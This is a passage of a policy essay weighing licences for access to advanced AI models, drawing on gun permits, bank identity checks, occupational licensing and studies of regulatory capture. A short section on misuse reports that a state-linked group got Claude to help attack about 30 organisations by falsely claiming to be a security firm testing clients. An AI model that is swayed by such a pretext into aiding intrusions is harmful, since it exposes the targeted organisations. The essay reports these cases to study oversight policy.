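Evidence from other licences can help show whether figures like these are realistic. American gun laws offer an unusually good test, because Connecticut introduced a handgun permit in 1995 and Missouri abolished one in 2007. To get Connecticut's permit, buyers had to pass a background check and take a safety course. Missouri had required buyers to get a permit from the local sheriff.

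To estimate what would have happened without the change in law, researchers build a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted mix of other states whose combined death rate closely followed Connecticut's before the change. If Connecticut's death rate later falls below the mix's, the law may be the reason. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, reviewed 17 studies that used this method and found the evidence for permits compelling, while results for other gun laws varied from place to place.

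One of those studies, by Rudolph and colleagues, compared Connecticut with a mix drawn from 39 states between 1984 and 2005. It linked the permit law to a 40% fall in the firearm homicide rate, though a simpler method gave a smaller fall. Another, by Crifasi and colleagues, linked Connecticut's law to 15% fewer firearm suicides and the repeal of Missouri's law to 16% more. The Missouri result disappeared when they used a different method.

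Two states are a small sample, and something else may have changed in either of them. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compares 48 states from 1976 to 2022, tracking how homicide rates changed within each state after its law changed. Permit laws were associated with an 18.3% lower rate of firearm homicide, though the true figure could plausibly be between 1.9% and 32%. They had no clear association with homicides without guns, as one would expect if the permits themselves were responsible.

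Siegel also looked at states that required a background check at every sale but no permit, and found no reduction in homicide. He suggests that permits might do better because applicants usually have to appear in person at a police agency, and because the agency searches state records, which include lesser offences and restraining orders that a federal database can miss.

That result is a problem for *The AI Driver's Licence*, which cited the apparent success of American background checks. It should also concern AI companies, because an automated passport check is more like a quick search at a shop counter than an appointment at a police station.

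The evidence that gun permits reduce homicides is still not conclusive. Siegel acknowledges that states may have adopted permits when their homicide rates were already low or falling. RAND's final review of American gun policy (2026), which drew on 207 studies, reports increased confidence, but only that permits "may reduce" homicides.

Even if gun permits save lives, AI licences may not work as well. Somebody has to sell, lend or steal a gun, but a model can be downloaded from anywhere in the world. Making guns slower to get can prevent a death because people often shoot each other in the heat of an argument, whereas a gang planning to extort money from a hospital has months to find another way to get a model. The effect of AI licences would also be harder to measure. Researchers can count thousands of shootings a year, but AI-assisted attacks that do comparable harm are rare enough that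 a similar study might find no effect even if the licences worked.

### What banks' identity checks achieve

The KYC rules for banks are closer to what AI companies do now. Banks are supposed to look harder at riskier customers. To test whether they do, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers (*Banking bad?*, 2024). They set up 12 shell companies, which exist only on paper, and contacted about 5,000 banks and 7,000 firms that arrange company bank accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). They chose some of the shell companies' locations to suggest corruption, tax evasion or terrorist financing, and others to look harmless.

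The banks hardly distinguished between them. A hint of terrorist financing did make banks more likely to refuse or not reply, but they tended to accept or reject risky companies outright instead of investigating them. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that they had to identify the company's real owner, so an employee's passport would have been enough.

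The banks were no more receptive to a company with $30 million in annual revenue than to one with $500,000. This slightly eases the worry that certifiers will approve rich customers without proper checks, although the experiment measured only responses to a first inquiry. Findley and colleagues think banks may follow routines regardless of risk or reward. Reviewers at an AI company who process thousands of applications could do the same.

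In an earlier experiment, described in *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that create shell companies. BYU News reported that nearly half of the firms did not collect the identity documents the law required. The rules existed almost everywhere, but a criminal needed to find only one firm that ignored them.

Estimates suggest that all this checking recovers little criminal money. Ronald Pol calculated that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion (Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021)). Pol cautions in his paper, *Anti-money laundering*, that the data are poor and the findings not definitive. More recent figures for the European Union are a little better. Organised crime there earns at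 least €139 billion a year, and the authorities confiscate less than 2% of it, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*.

The amount of money confiscated is an incomplete measure of success because it doesn't count criminals who were deterred by a bank's questions. But if many had been deterred, money laundering should have shrunk as a share of the economy. El Khoury (2026), in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a review published by the International Monetary Fund, reports that it hasn't. Much of the money bypasses banks through disguised trade deals and informal networks. People could similarly avoid AI certification by using open-weight models.

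Identity checks have been more useful for solving crimes. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), GAO, Congress's auditor, surveyed investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. More than 72% had used the reports that banks file under these rules, most often to identify new suspects or expand a case. An AI company that knows its users' real names could help investigators in the same way. That help is valuable when a criminal steals money over several years, but less so when a single attack can shut down a hospital.

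The GAO also estimated that complying with the rules cost 11 American banks between about $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. Verifying customers' identities made up 29% of the cost on average. The three smallest banks each spent about 2% of their operating budgets on compliance, while the three largest spent less than 1%. A legal duty to vet AI users would probably also take a larger share of small AI companies' budgets, unless they could share a certifier.

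### What occupational licences do to quality and price

Most research on licensed occupations measures how well honest people do their work, so it provides little evidence on whether licensing stops criminals. It is still relevant to AI because someone has to pay the security researchers and biologists who would need a licence. If licensing makes their work more expensive without making it better, hospitals will get less protection for their money.

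In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some states license more than others do. They estimated that licensing an occupation reduces the total value that workers and customers get from it by about 12%. Customers seem to think licensed workers are better, since they are willing to pay more for them, but this offsets only 80% of the rise in prices. Licensing looked more favourable in occupations where it is common, perhaps because states tend to license the occupations where it does most good.

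Studies of home repairs are less favourable to licensing. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) used data from an online marketplace where customers posted more than a million requests in 2015, according to the builders' magazine JLC's *Research*. Where licensing was stricter, competition was weaker and prices higher, but customers gave no better reviews and were no more likely to return. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* (Blair and Fisher) examined 21 million observations from another large marketplace and found that licensing made tradespeople 25% less likely to accept a job.

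The case for licensing is stronger when mistakes are dangerous and hard to spot. Customers can easily see a bad paint job, so they may not need a licence to protect them. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C*, a list of earlier studies, includes evidence that licensing improved midwives' work, but none that it improved the work of dentists or nurse practitioners. The institute campaigns against most licensing, so it had little reason to exaggerate the benefit for midwives' work. A hospital that hires someone to search its software for flaws can't easily tell a thorough search from a careless one, so the case for a practical test is stronger for security researchers than for painters.

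A licence is also worth money to its holder. Hartley and Kleiner (2026) found in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* that licensed workers in 44 countries earned 6% to 19% more than similar unlicensed workers. Some of this premium may reflect greater skill, but the rest would give approved security firms the same motive as North Carolina's dentists to keep newcomers out.

### How people have misused AI accounts

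AI companies have begun to publish cases of misuse. The cases show that a particular kind of failure happens, but not how often, because companies report only what they detect and choose to disclose.

In November 2025, before it began vetting security professionals, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The group had deceived the model partly by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. A human reviewer might have exposed the lie by asking for the firm's registration and its clients' consent. But a government can set up a real security firm, so the check might only have delayed the attack.

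Anthropic caught the scientists it blocked in September 2026 by monitoring their use of Claude. A licence could make misuse easier for people with good credentials if a company monitored users less closely because it had vetted them.

Criminals can also use the accounts of honest customers. In early 2025, Microsoft described a group that had collected customers' leaked login details for its AI services and sold access to other people, who used it to make abusive images. Vetting customers would not have prevented this, since the account holders had done nothing wrong. OpenAI's requirement for a physical security key should make theft harder, but it can't stop a vetted user from doing work for someone who failed the check.

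In these cases, monitoring and account security mattered at least as much as the initial check. The cases don't show whether vetted users misuse AI less often than others. A fair comparison would need both groups to have access to similar AI abilities and face similar monitoring, but vetted users have access to more dangerous abilities and may attract more scrutiny.

### How long a restriction can work

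Licensing stops preventing misuse once people who are refused a licence can download an equally capable model. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models overall. That estimate is more than a year old and combines many kinds of test, so the gap for hacking could be longer or shorter. But if it is about right, attackers who fail a check today will be able to download a model as good as the one they were refused in about three months.

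The delay before a comparable model becomes free to download changes the earlier calculation. If a licence remains in force for a year and the free model appears after three months, the licence hinders attackers for a quarter of the year, but honest applicants have to pass the check for all of it. They can also use the free model, but it may be harder to run and come without support.

Some people have proposed restricting the computing power needed to build advanced AI models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and to report those who fit a high-risk profile. Cloud companies already measure how much computing each customer uses and can cut a customer off at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

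This could slow a developer who wanted to release a dangerous model. It would do much less about models already in circulation, because Egan and Heim focus on the computing used to train a model and leave aside the computing used to run it. They also say cloud companies would have to cooperate with one another to prevent evasion. In 2023, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* estimated that a developer could train Falcon, then among the most capable open models, for less than $1 million. Any threshold would have to keep falling to catch models of the same ability, and would eventually cover a great many ordinary businesses.

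Vetting might lengthen the gap a little. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, collected over more than 16 million exchanges. A good identity check would make that many false accounts more expensive to create. But it would have to cover ordinary accounts, since the companies were copying general abilities, and that would bring back the drawbacks of a universal licence.

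### Where certification is worth trying

Even three months can be a valuable head start for people who maintain software that updates itself. It helps much less with an old hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues fixes. Maintainers also need to get their licences within days, because time spent on an application shortens the head start.

Certification therefore suits the most advanced hacking abilities, each for a few months. Once an ability became available in open-weight models, the company could release it to everybody and restrict only the next one, though the vetting programme itself might be permanent. Restricting an ability after criminals can download it would mainly hinder the people who fix software.

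A longer restriction makes more sense for the riskiest biological tools, such as those trained on data about dangerous pathogens. Few people need them, most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them, and the harm from an engineered virus might be irreversible. Companies that sell DNA provide a second check on anyone the licensing fails to stop. But this restriction, too, works only if nobody publishes an equivalent tool. For writing, ordinary programming and general questions, there are so many honest users, and the typical harm is so small, that the burden of licensing would far outweigh the harm it prevented.

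AI companies could replace much of this guesswork with data from their access programmes:

| Condition | Useful data |
|---|---|
| The check separates dangerous from honest applicants | The share of false test applications it approves, and the share of refusals that an independent reviewer would reverse |
| People it refuses can't go elsewhere | Which models investigators find that attackers used, and when an open-weight model matches the restricted one on the same test |
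| People it admits behave well | Confirmed cases of misuse for every 1,000 approved users, compared with unvetted users under similar monitoring |
| Accounts stay with their holders | How many approved accounts thieves take over or holders share |

A low number of confirmed cases would not prove much by itself. If a company monitored 3,000 approved users perfectly and found no misuse, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one user in 1,000 was dangerous. In the example of the universal licence, about one admitted user in 49,000 is dangerous, so the company would probably find no misuse among 3,000 users whether its check was good or useless.

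Testers could get an answer much sooner by submitting false applications. If they sent 100 convincing ones and the company refused 80, the true refusal rate for applications of that quality would probably be between about 71% and 87%. The company would also need to know how many honest applicants it was refusing.

The benefit to defenders is easier to measure. When a company has more qualified applicants than places, it could admit them in random order and compare how many serious flaws the early and late groups fixed before the late group got access. If the early group fixed few extra flaws, the head start would not be worth the cost of the checks.

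## Do regulators hired from industry favour industry?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is generally "designed and operated primarily for [the industry's] benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). He reasoned that industries want things only a government can give them, such as protection from new competitors, and can offer politicians votes and money in return. He used occupational licensing as one of his test cases.

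Stigler's theory of capture doesn't require anyone to move between government and industry. In a 2006 review, *Regulatory Capture*, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó treated the revolving door as only one of several routes to capture. He also discussed how the revolving door could do some good, since officials who hope for a job in industry have a reason to become experts.

Officials at an AI certifier might favour industry because they came from AI companies or because they hope to work for them later. Both reasons could apply to a researcher who leaves Google for two years of public service and then goes back. But there is much less evidence about officials who come from industry than about those who leave for it.

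### How an official might come to favour a company

| Influence | Whom it affects | How it could sway a decision about access |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of a job | Anyone who might leave for industry | A reviewer approves a security firm's weak application because the firm is hiring |
| Retained shares | Mostly people from industry, and investors | An official who owns part of an AI company wants it to have more customers |
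| Friendship and shared outlook | Mostly people from industry | An official takes a former colleague's word that an applicant is reliable |
| Dependence on industry knowledge | Everyone, including career civil servants | An agency without its own experts accepts a company's account of what its model can do |

The first of these works like a gamble. An official who wants a job in industry gains from leniency when

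Δp × V > q × F

Here Δp is how much going easy on a company raises the official's chance of a job there, and V is how much more the job is worth than staying in government. q is the chance that somebody detects the favour, and F is what the official would then lose.

Suppose a favour raises an official's chance of an industry job by five percentage points, and the job pays $60,000 a year more for five years. The favour is worth 5% of $300,000, or $15,000, to the official. If the official has a 1% chance of being caught and would then lose $500,000 in future earnings, the expected penalty is $5,000, which is less than the favour is worth. If the job is at an AI company and pays $1 million a year more, the same favour is worth $250,000. These figures are invented, but they show why large pay gaps matter even when a favour barely changes the chance of getting the job.

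A rival theory is that leniency makes officials less employable. A law firm that defends companies against a regulator may prefer to hire someone who has shown they can build a strong case. Δp is then negative, so officials don't gain from leniency, however valuable the job is. Under one version, the "regulatory schooling" hypothesis, officials also gain by making rules complicated, because they can later sell their knowledge of them. An official who licensed AI access with this motive might, rather than approve too many users, design an application process so intricate that applicants had to hire former officials to get through it.

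### Officials who leave for industry

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later leave for law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

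An examiner might simply have liked a firm whose applications were good. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways:

- **Neighbouring firms.** Examiners couldn't know who would have a vacancy, so they had a reason to please several firms. They granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to firms in the same postal district as the one that eventually hired them.
- **Hiring years.** The favouritism was strongest when firms were recruiting examiners and weaker in recessions.
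- **Old universities.** Examiners who later left tended to find jobs near where they had studied, and they granted more patents to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.
- **Quality.** Patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

The office also assigns applications to examiners almost at random within each technical field, so the examiners could not have produced these results by choosing easy cases. Together, the tests are strong evidence that some examiners favoured possible employers. They don't show that anyone struck a deal, since an examiner may just avoid annoying a firm where she would like to work.

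Enforcement lawyers at the SEC, the securities regulator, seem to behave differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tracks 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measures toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case led to criminal proceedings and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

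About 31% of the SEC lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than one with a middling amount, was associated with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's SEC cases. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also each about 7% more likely. This fits the theory that firms want lawyers who have shown their skill. But on some measures, lawyers were more lenient if they worked in Washington or joined a firm that already employed many former SEC staff.

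The study includes only cases that the SEC filed, a large gap that its authors acknowledge. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer's client might have dropped the investigation much earlier. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached that stage. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

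Both sets of results may be right. A patent examiner can directly favour a firm that might hire her, and the firm will notice because the office's letters carry her name. An SEC lawyer who wins a large penalty hurts the defendant but may impress the defendant's law firm. Vetting AI users would be more like examining patents, because one official would decide many similar applications, often from security firms or banks that might want to hire that official. Supervision may also be weak. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, patent supervisors have so little time that their approval of junior examiners' decisions is mostly a "rubber stamp".

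The evidence on bank supervisors is less direct. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the CVs of 34,064 current and former US banking regulators from a professional networking site. More supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were getting jobs by being lenient. Regulatory agencies also recruited more people at those times. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* similarly found that firms appointed between 10.3% and 28.9% more former regulators after the rules that applied to them became substantially stricter.

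Both findings suggest that companies hire regulators partly for their knowledge. But Lucca and colleagues did not observe how individual supervisors treated particular banks. They accept that their data can't rule out that some supervisors did favours for future employers, even while banks in general were hiring people who understood the new rules.

In 1986 Jeffrey Cohen studied how commissioners voted at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. According to Lucca and colleagues' summary of his results, commissioners who went on to work in the industry voted in its favour more often in their final year. Officials who are about to leave have the strongest reason to please an employer and the least time left in which they could be fired. The patent and communications studies give reason for concern about officials who are looking for work, although the SEC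 and banking studies show that the revolving door doesn't always produce leniency.

### Officials who come from industry

Fewer studies test whether officials favour the industry they came from. In 1979 William Gormley found that communications commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were more likely to vote for broadcasters. Cohen later found that the commissioners' backgrounds explained little about their votes. The commission had only a handful of members at a time, so a few individuals could have changed either result.

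deHaan and colleagues also tested entry, using a smaller set of 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms got much the same results as those who had not. This is mildly reassuring, but a lawyer who used to defend many different companies probably has weaker loyalties than an executive who spent ten years building one AI company and still owns part of it.

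The research doesn't establish whether people hired from industry favour industry. None of these studies measured the shares officials kept or their friendships, which are the influences most likely to affect them. A certifier should therefore worry more about where its staff hope to work next than about where they worked before, and treat retained shares as a separate problem.

### The people who have run AI policy

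The best-documented conflict of interest in American AI policy concerns David Sacks, who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the start of President Trump's second term. He served as a "special government employee", a temporary post limited to 130 days' work a year, and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded.

Weiss (2025) reported in Fortune that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had disposed of more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks himself. Sacks also sold shares in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. But public documents showed that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to an NPR report on Michigan Public's website (2025).

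The White House gave Sacks waivers so that he could work on policies affecting what he still owned. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* quoted one from March 2025, which covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, meaning decisions that affect a whole class of companies, such as a rule for all crypto exchanges. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that he had received "sham ethics waivers" without a rigorous, objective analysis. In September 2025, Senator Warren's office asked him how many days he had worked, to check whether he had exceeded his limit. His spokeswoman said that year that he had followed the ethics rules and that the job had cost him money.

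Sacks had stakes in 400 companies, so he had little to gain from favouring any one of them, but he could gain from light regulation of the whole industry. He resigned from the post in March 2026, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. That was before the government began restricting access to Anthropic's models. He remained co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, and in September CBS News still called him a top Trump adviser on AI.

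Other officials have simpler links to industry. Michael Kratsios, who became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser who had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Krishnan planned to start an outside institution for AI policy. If AI companies funded it, his move would resemble taking a job in industry, but it could also be independent of them.

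Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had run a financial firm, not an AI company. He signed the letter that restricted Anthropic's models in June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

The revolving door between government and industry turns both ways at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the Center, but then dropped him.

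Accounts differ on why Burns lost the job. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department said only that it had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still joining. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cited a Washington Post report that he lost it after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already in a legal dispute with the company. If the Post was right, officials may have been guarding against bias towards Anthropic or excluding Burns because they disliked the company. A rule barring people from industry would need to apply to every company equally.

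His replacement, Chris Fall, had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios. Arvind Raman, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over as acting head, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026) described the directorship as his first federal post. Neither Fall nor Raman came from an AI company.

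Jade Leung worked on AI governance at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build the institute's technical research.

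Evidence of bias would have to come from officials' decisions rather than from these careers, for example if an official approved weaker applications from one company's customers than from another's. Kelly's move to Anthropic doesn't show that she treated the company leniently, and Lutnick's lack of a background in AI doesn't show that he was right to restrict its models.

### Why governments hire from industry anyway

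Hadfield and Clark describe a "technical deficit", meaning that legislators and regulators struggle to turn broad legal aims into precise requirements for AI systems. They also warn against relying on industry to fill the gap, because many of these requirements involve choices about values that the public should make through people it can hold to account. When the government hires an expert from industry, it gets technical advice from someone who now works for an organisation that answers to voters, rather than from a company's lobbyist.

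Refusing to hire from industry would therefore not remove the last influence in the table. Civil servants who had never trained a large model would have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic how one could be misused, and they might not notice a self-serving answer. A former employee who knows where a company's tests are weak could question the company more effectively. Some insiders would therefore probably make an agency stricter, if they were willing to challenge former colleagues.

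Regulators struggle to recruit and keep experts because industry pays more. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that patent examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent lawyer can start at $160,000. The gap is much wider in AI. The US government's general pay scale stops at a little under $200,000, and leading AI companies pay senior researchers several times that, often partly in shares.

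Banking regulators had trouble keeping staff even with a smaller pay gap. Lucca and colleagues found that about 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The best educated left soonest.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when, in November 2026, President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). An agency with such a long vacancy might reasonably prefer a capable candidate with a conflict of interest to no candidate, provided that it can manage the conflict.

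### What the remedies achieve and cost

**Cooling-off periods** reduce V, the value of a future job, by making the official wait for it. Suppose an AI job is worth an extra $1 million a year for five years. A one-year wait removes only a fifth of the gain, so the official may still profit from doing a favour. The official may also be able to do some of the new job during the wait. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of its clients for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still advise them behind the scenes.

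The best direct test of revolving-door laws, which restrict officials' work for industry after they leave office, found little lasting effect on prices. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compared electricity prices, which state commissioners regulate, across American states that adopted the laws at different times between 1960 and 1996. If commissioners had been keeping prices high to please future employers, the laws should have lowered prices. Industrial customers' prices were lower for about three years, but household and commercial prices did not change.

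Electricity prices are a blunt measure, since regulators eventually have to let companies cover rising costs. But commissioners in states with these laws were less likely to work in the private sector afterwards and served shorter terms, so the public lost some of their experience. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their evidence of favouritism doesn't by itself justify a cooling-off period, which could deter talented people from becoming examiners and weaken examiners' incentive to work hard.

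Sheila Bair, who ran the US bank-deposit insurer during the 2008 financial crisis, wanted to ban regulators for life from working for institutions they had regulated. PBS contrasted her view with that of Amit Seru, one of the researchers behind the study of bankers' CVs, who doubted that the revolving door was to blame for poor regulation. A lifetime ban would be especially hard on AI regulators. A 30-year-old researcher who had tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be barred from three of the best employers in the field for the rest of her career. A narrower ban on joining any applicant whose case she had decided in the past year or two would remove the most direct temptation and leave her plenty of other jobs.

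An official who holds $5 million of shares in an AI company gains $50,000 from a decision that raises their value by 1%. **Divestment**, or selling the shares, removes that gain. The studies described here don't test how much divestment changes decisions, but the argument for it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives.

Having to sell their holdings can still put people off. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites reports that Sacks's role shrank to part-time because he did not want to give up Craft Ventures or go through Senate confirmation. American law reduces the cost of selling for regular officials by letting them postpone capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. But an official with shares in an unlisted company may not find a buyer. For a job that decides who gets access to AI, the government should insist on a sale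 and accept that some candidates will refuse.

**Recusal**, or staying out of decisions that involve a conflict, is less of a burden because the official keeps the shares and the job. It works when someone else can take over, which is difficult if few people hold many posts. For example, in November 2026 the US intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, also became interim head of the White House cyber office while keeping his intelligence and AI duties, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Recusal also works poorly in an industry with a few dominant companies, because a former employee of one may have to avoid a large part of the agency's work.

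**Higher pay** makes an industry job relatively less valuable and gives the official more to lose from being caught. It should also attract better candidates, which none of the other remedies does. Matching AI salaries would be expensive, though. Paying 30 specialists an extra $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, which is Sexton's figure for the Center's whole budget. Lawmakers might agree to this for a small team. DeHaan and colleagues list higher salaries only as an option and do not test them.

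Mixed panels limit the effect of one person's bias. A panel might include a former AI engineer, a career civil servant and an independent security researcher. The closest evidence comes from American appeals courts, where Cass Sunstein and colleagues found that judges voted less along party lines when they sat with a judge appointed by a president of the other party. That finding may not apply to AI certifiers. Three reviewers also cost more than one, so panels would suit refusals and difficult cases better than routine approvals, especially when defenders need access within days.

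Two simpler measures follow from the patent study. An agency could assign applications at random, so that no reviewer could choose a friend's case. It could also leave the reviewer's name off its decisions, which would make it harder for a firm to know whom to reward for a favourable one.

### A former executive and a rival's customer

Suppose the US government creates an agency to license users, and a former OpenAI executive joins it. A security contractor that protects hospitals applies to use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. If the executive rejects the application, the contractor may turn to OpenAI instead.

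A simple rule about former employers probably wouldn't cover this conflict. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials, for one year, out of specific cases in which their former employer is a party. OpenAI isn't a party to this case, because the applicant is the contractor and the model belongs to Anthropic. Under the rules, officials should also consider other circumstances that would make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality, but much of that judgement is left to them and their ethics advisers.

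The executive might refuse because he owns OpenAI shares or hopes to return to the company. He might also sincerely believe that OpenAI's vetting is better, having helped to design it. Selling the shares removes the first motive and a limit on returning to OpenAI weakens the second, but neither changes his opinion of Anthropic. None of the studies tests whether officials are harsh towards a former employer's rivals, so the size of this risk is unknown.

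The agency could extend his recusal to customers of OpenAI's competitors, but with the ban on cases involving OpenAI itself, he would have almost nothing left to decide. It would be better to have him help write the practical test for security researchers and let other officials decide the applications. Outsiders could check that the test didn't favour people who had trained on OpenAI's models.

If the agency is too small to spare him, it could hide the model's name from reviewers, since a contractor's honesty and competence shouldn't depend on whether it wants to use Mythos or an OpenAI model with similar abilities. A separate official could then match the approved contractor to the product. This wouldn't work if the contractor's identity revealed its supplier, so a panel should still review refusals.

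Random assignment would also let the agency check his record. Suppose he approves 80% of 200 applicants who want OpenAI's models but only 60% of 200 who want Anthropic's, while his colleagues approve about 75% of each. So large a difference would very rarely arise by chance. It wouldn't prove that he meant to help OpenAI, but it would be a good reason to have someone else reconsider all 400 applications.

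## What happens when companies help write the rules

Even an impartial official has to apply the rules as written. If a law on user licences accepted a working credit card as proof of identity, honest reviewers would admit many attackers. So it matters who suggested the wording, and AI companies have many ways to suggest it.

Not all industry influence on policy is harmful. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count it as capture only if the resulting policy goes against the public interest. By that definition, a company that points out a mistake in a draft law has influenced policy but hasn't captured it.

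### Channels of influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were current or former congressional staff, five were researchers and academics, and ten worked at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of them in Europe. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The lead author showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time.

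| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the US a race with China |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for university laboratories |
| Control of information | 9 | OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to people who build AI |
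| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who share its views |

Companies can set the agenda by influencing which problems officials worry about and which solutions they consider, often before anyone has drafted a law. They can also supply something close to a first draft. Anthropic published its own safety policy in 2023, and several companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Some of the experts worried that lawmakers would start from these texts instead of asking what the public needed.

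Companies can gain influence by funding research without corrupting anyone. Few universities can afford the computing power needed to study the largest models, so academics depend on companies for it. A company can also fund researchers who already agree with it, which makes those researchers' views more prominent.

The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The list may also have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had. The experts also named 14 different goals for regulation, so they might have disagreed about which policies went against the public interest.

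Later research has added examples but hasn't settled how often capture happens. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorted companies' and governments' tactics into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had shared among themselves but in only 3% of the 75 that came from a systematic search of Reuters, so the results clearly depend on who picks the articles. The tactics were also hard to classify. Two people read each article, and for 35 of the 100 they initially agreed on none of the tactics. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and their list is more useful as a guide to what to look for.

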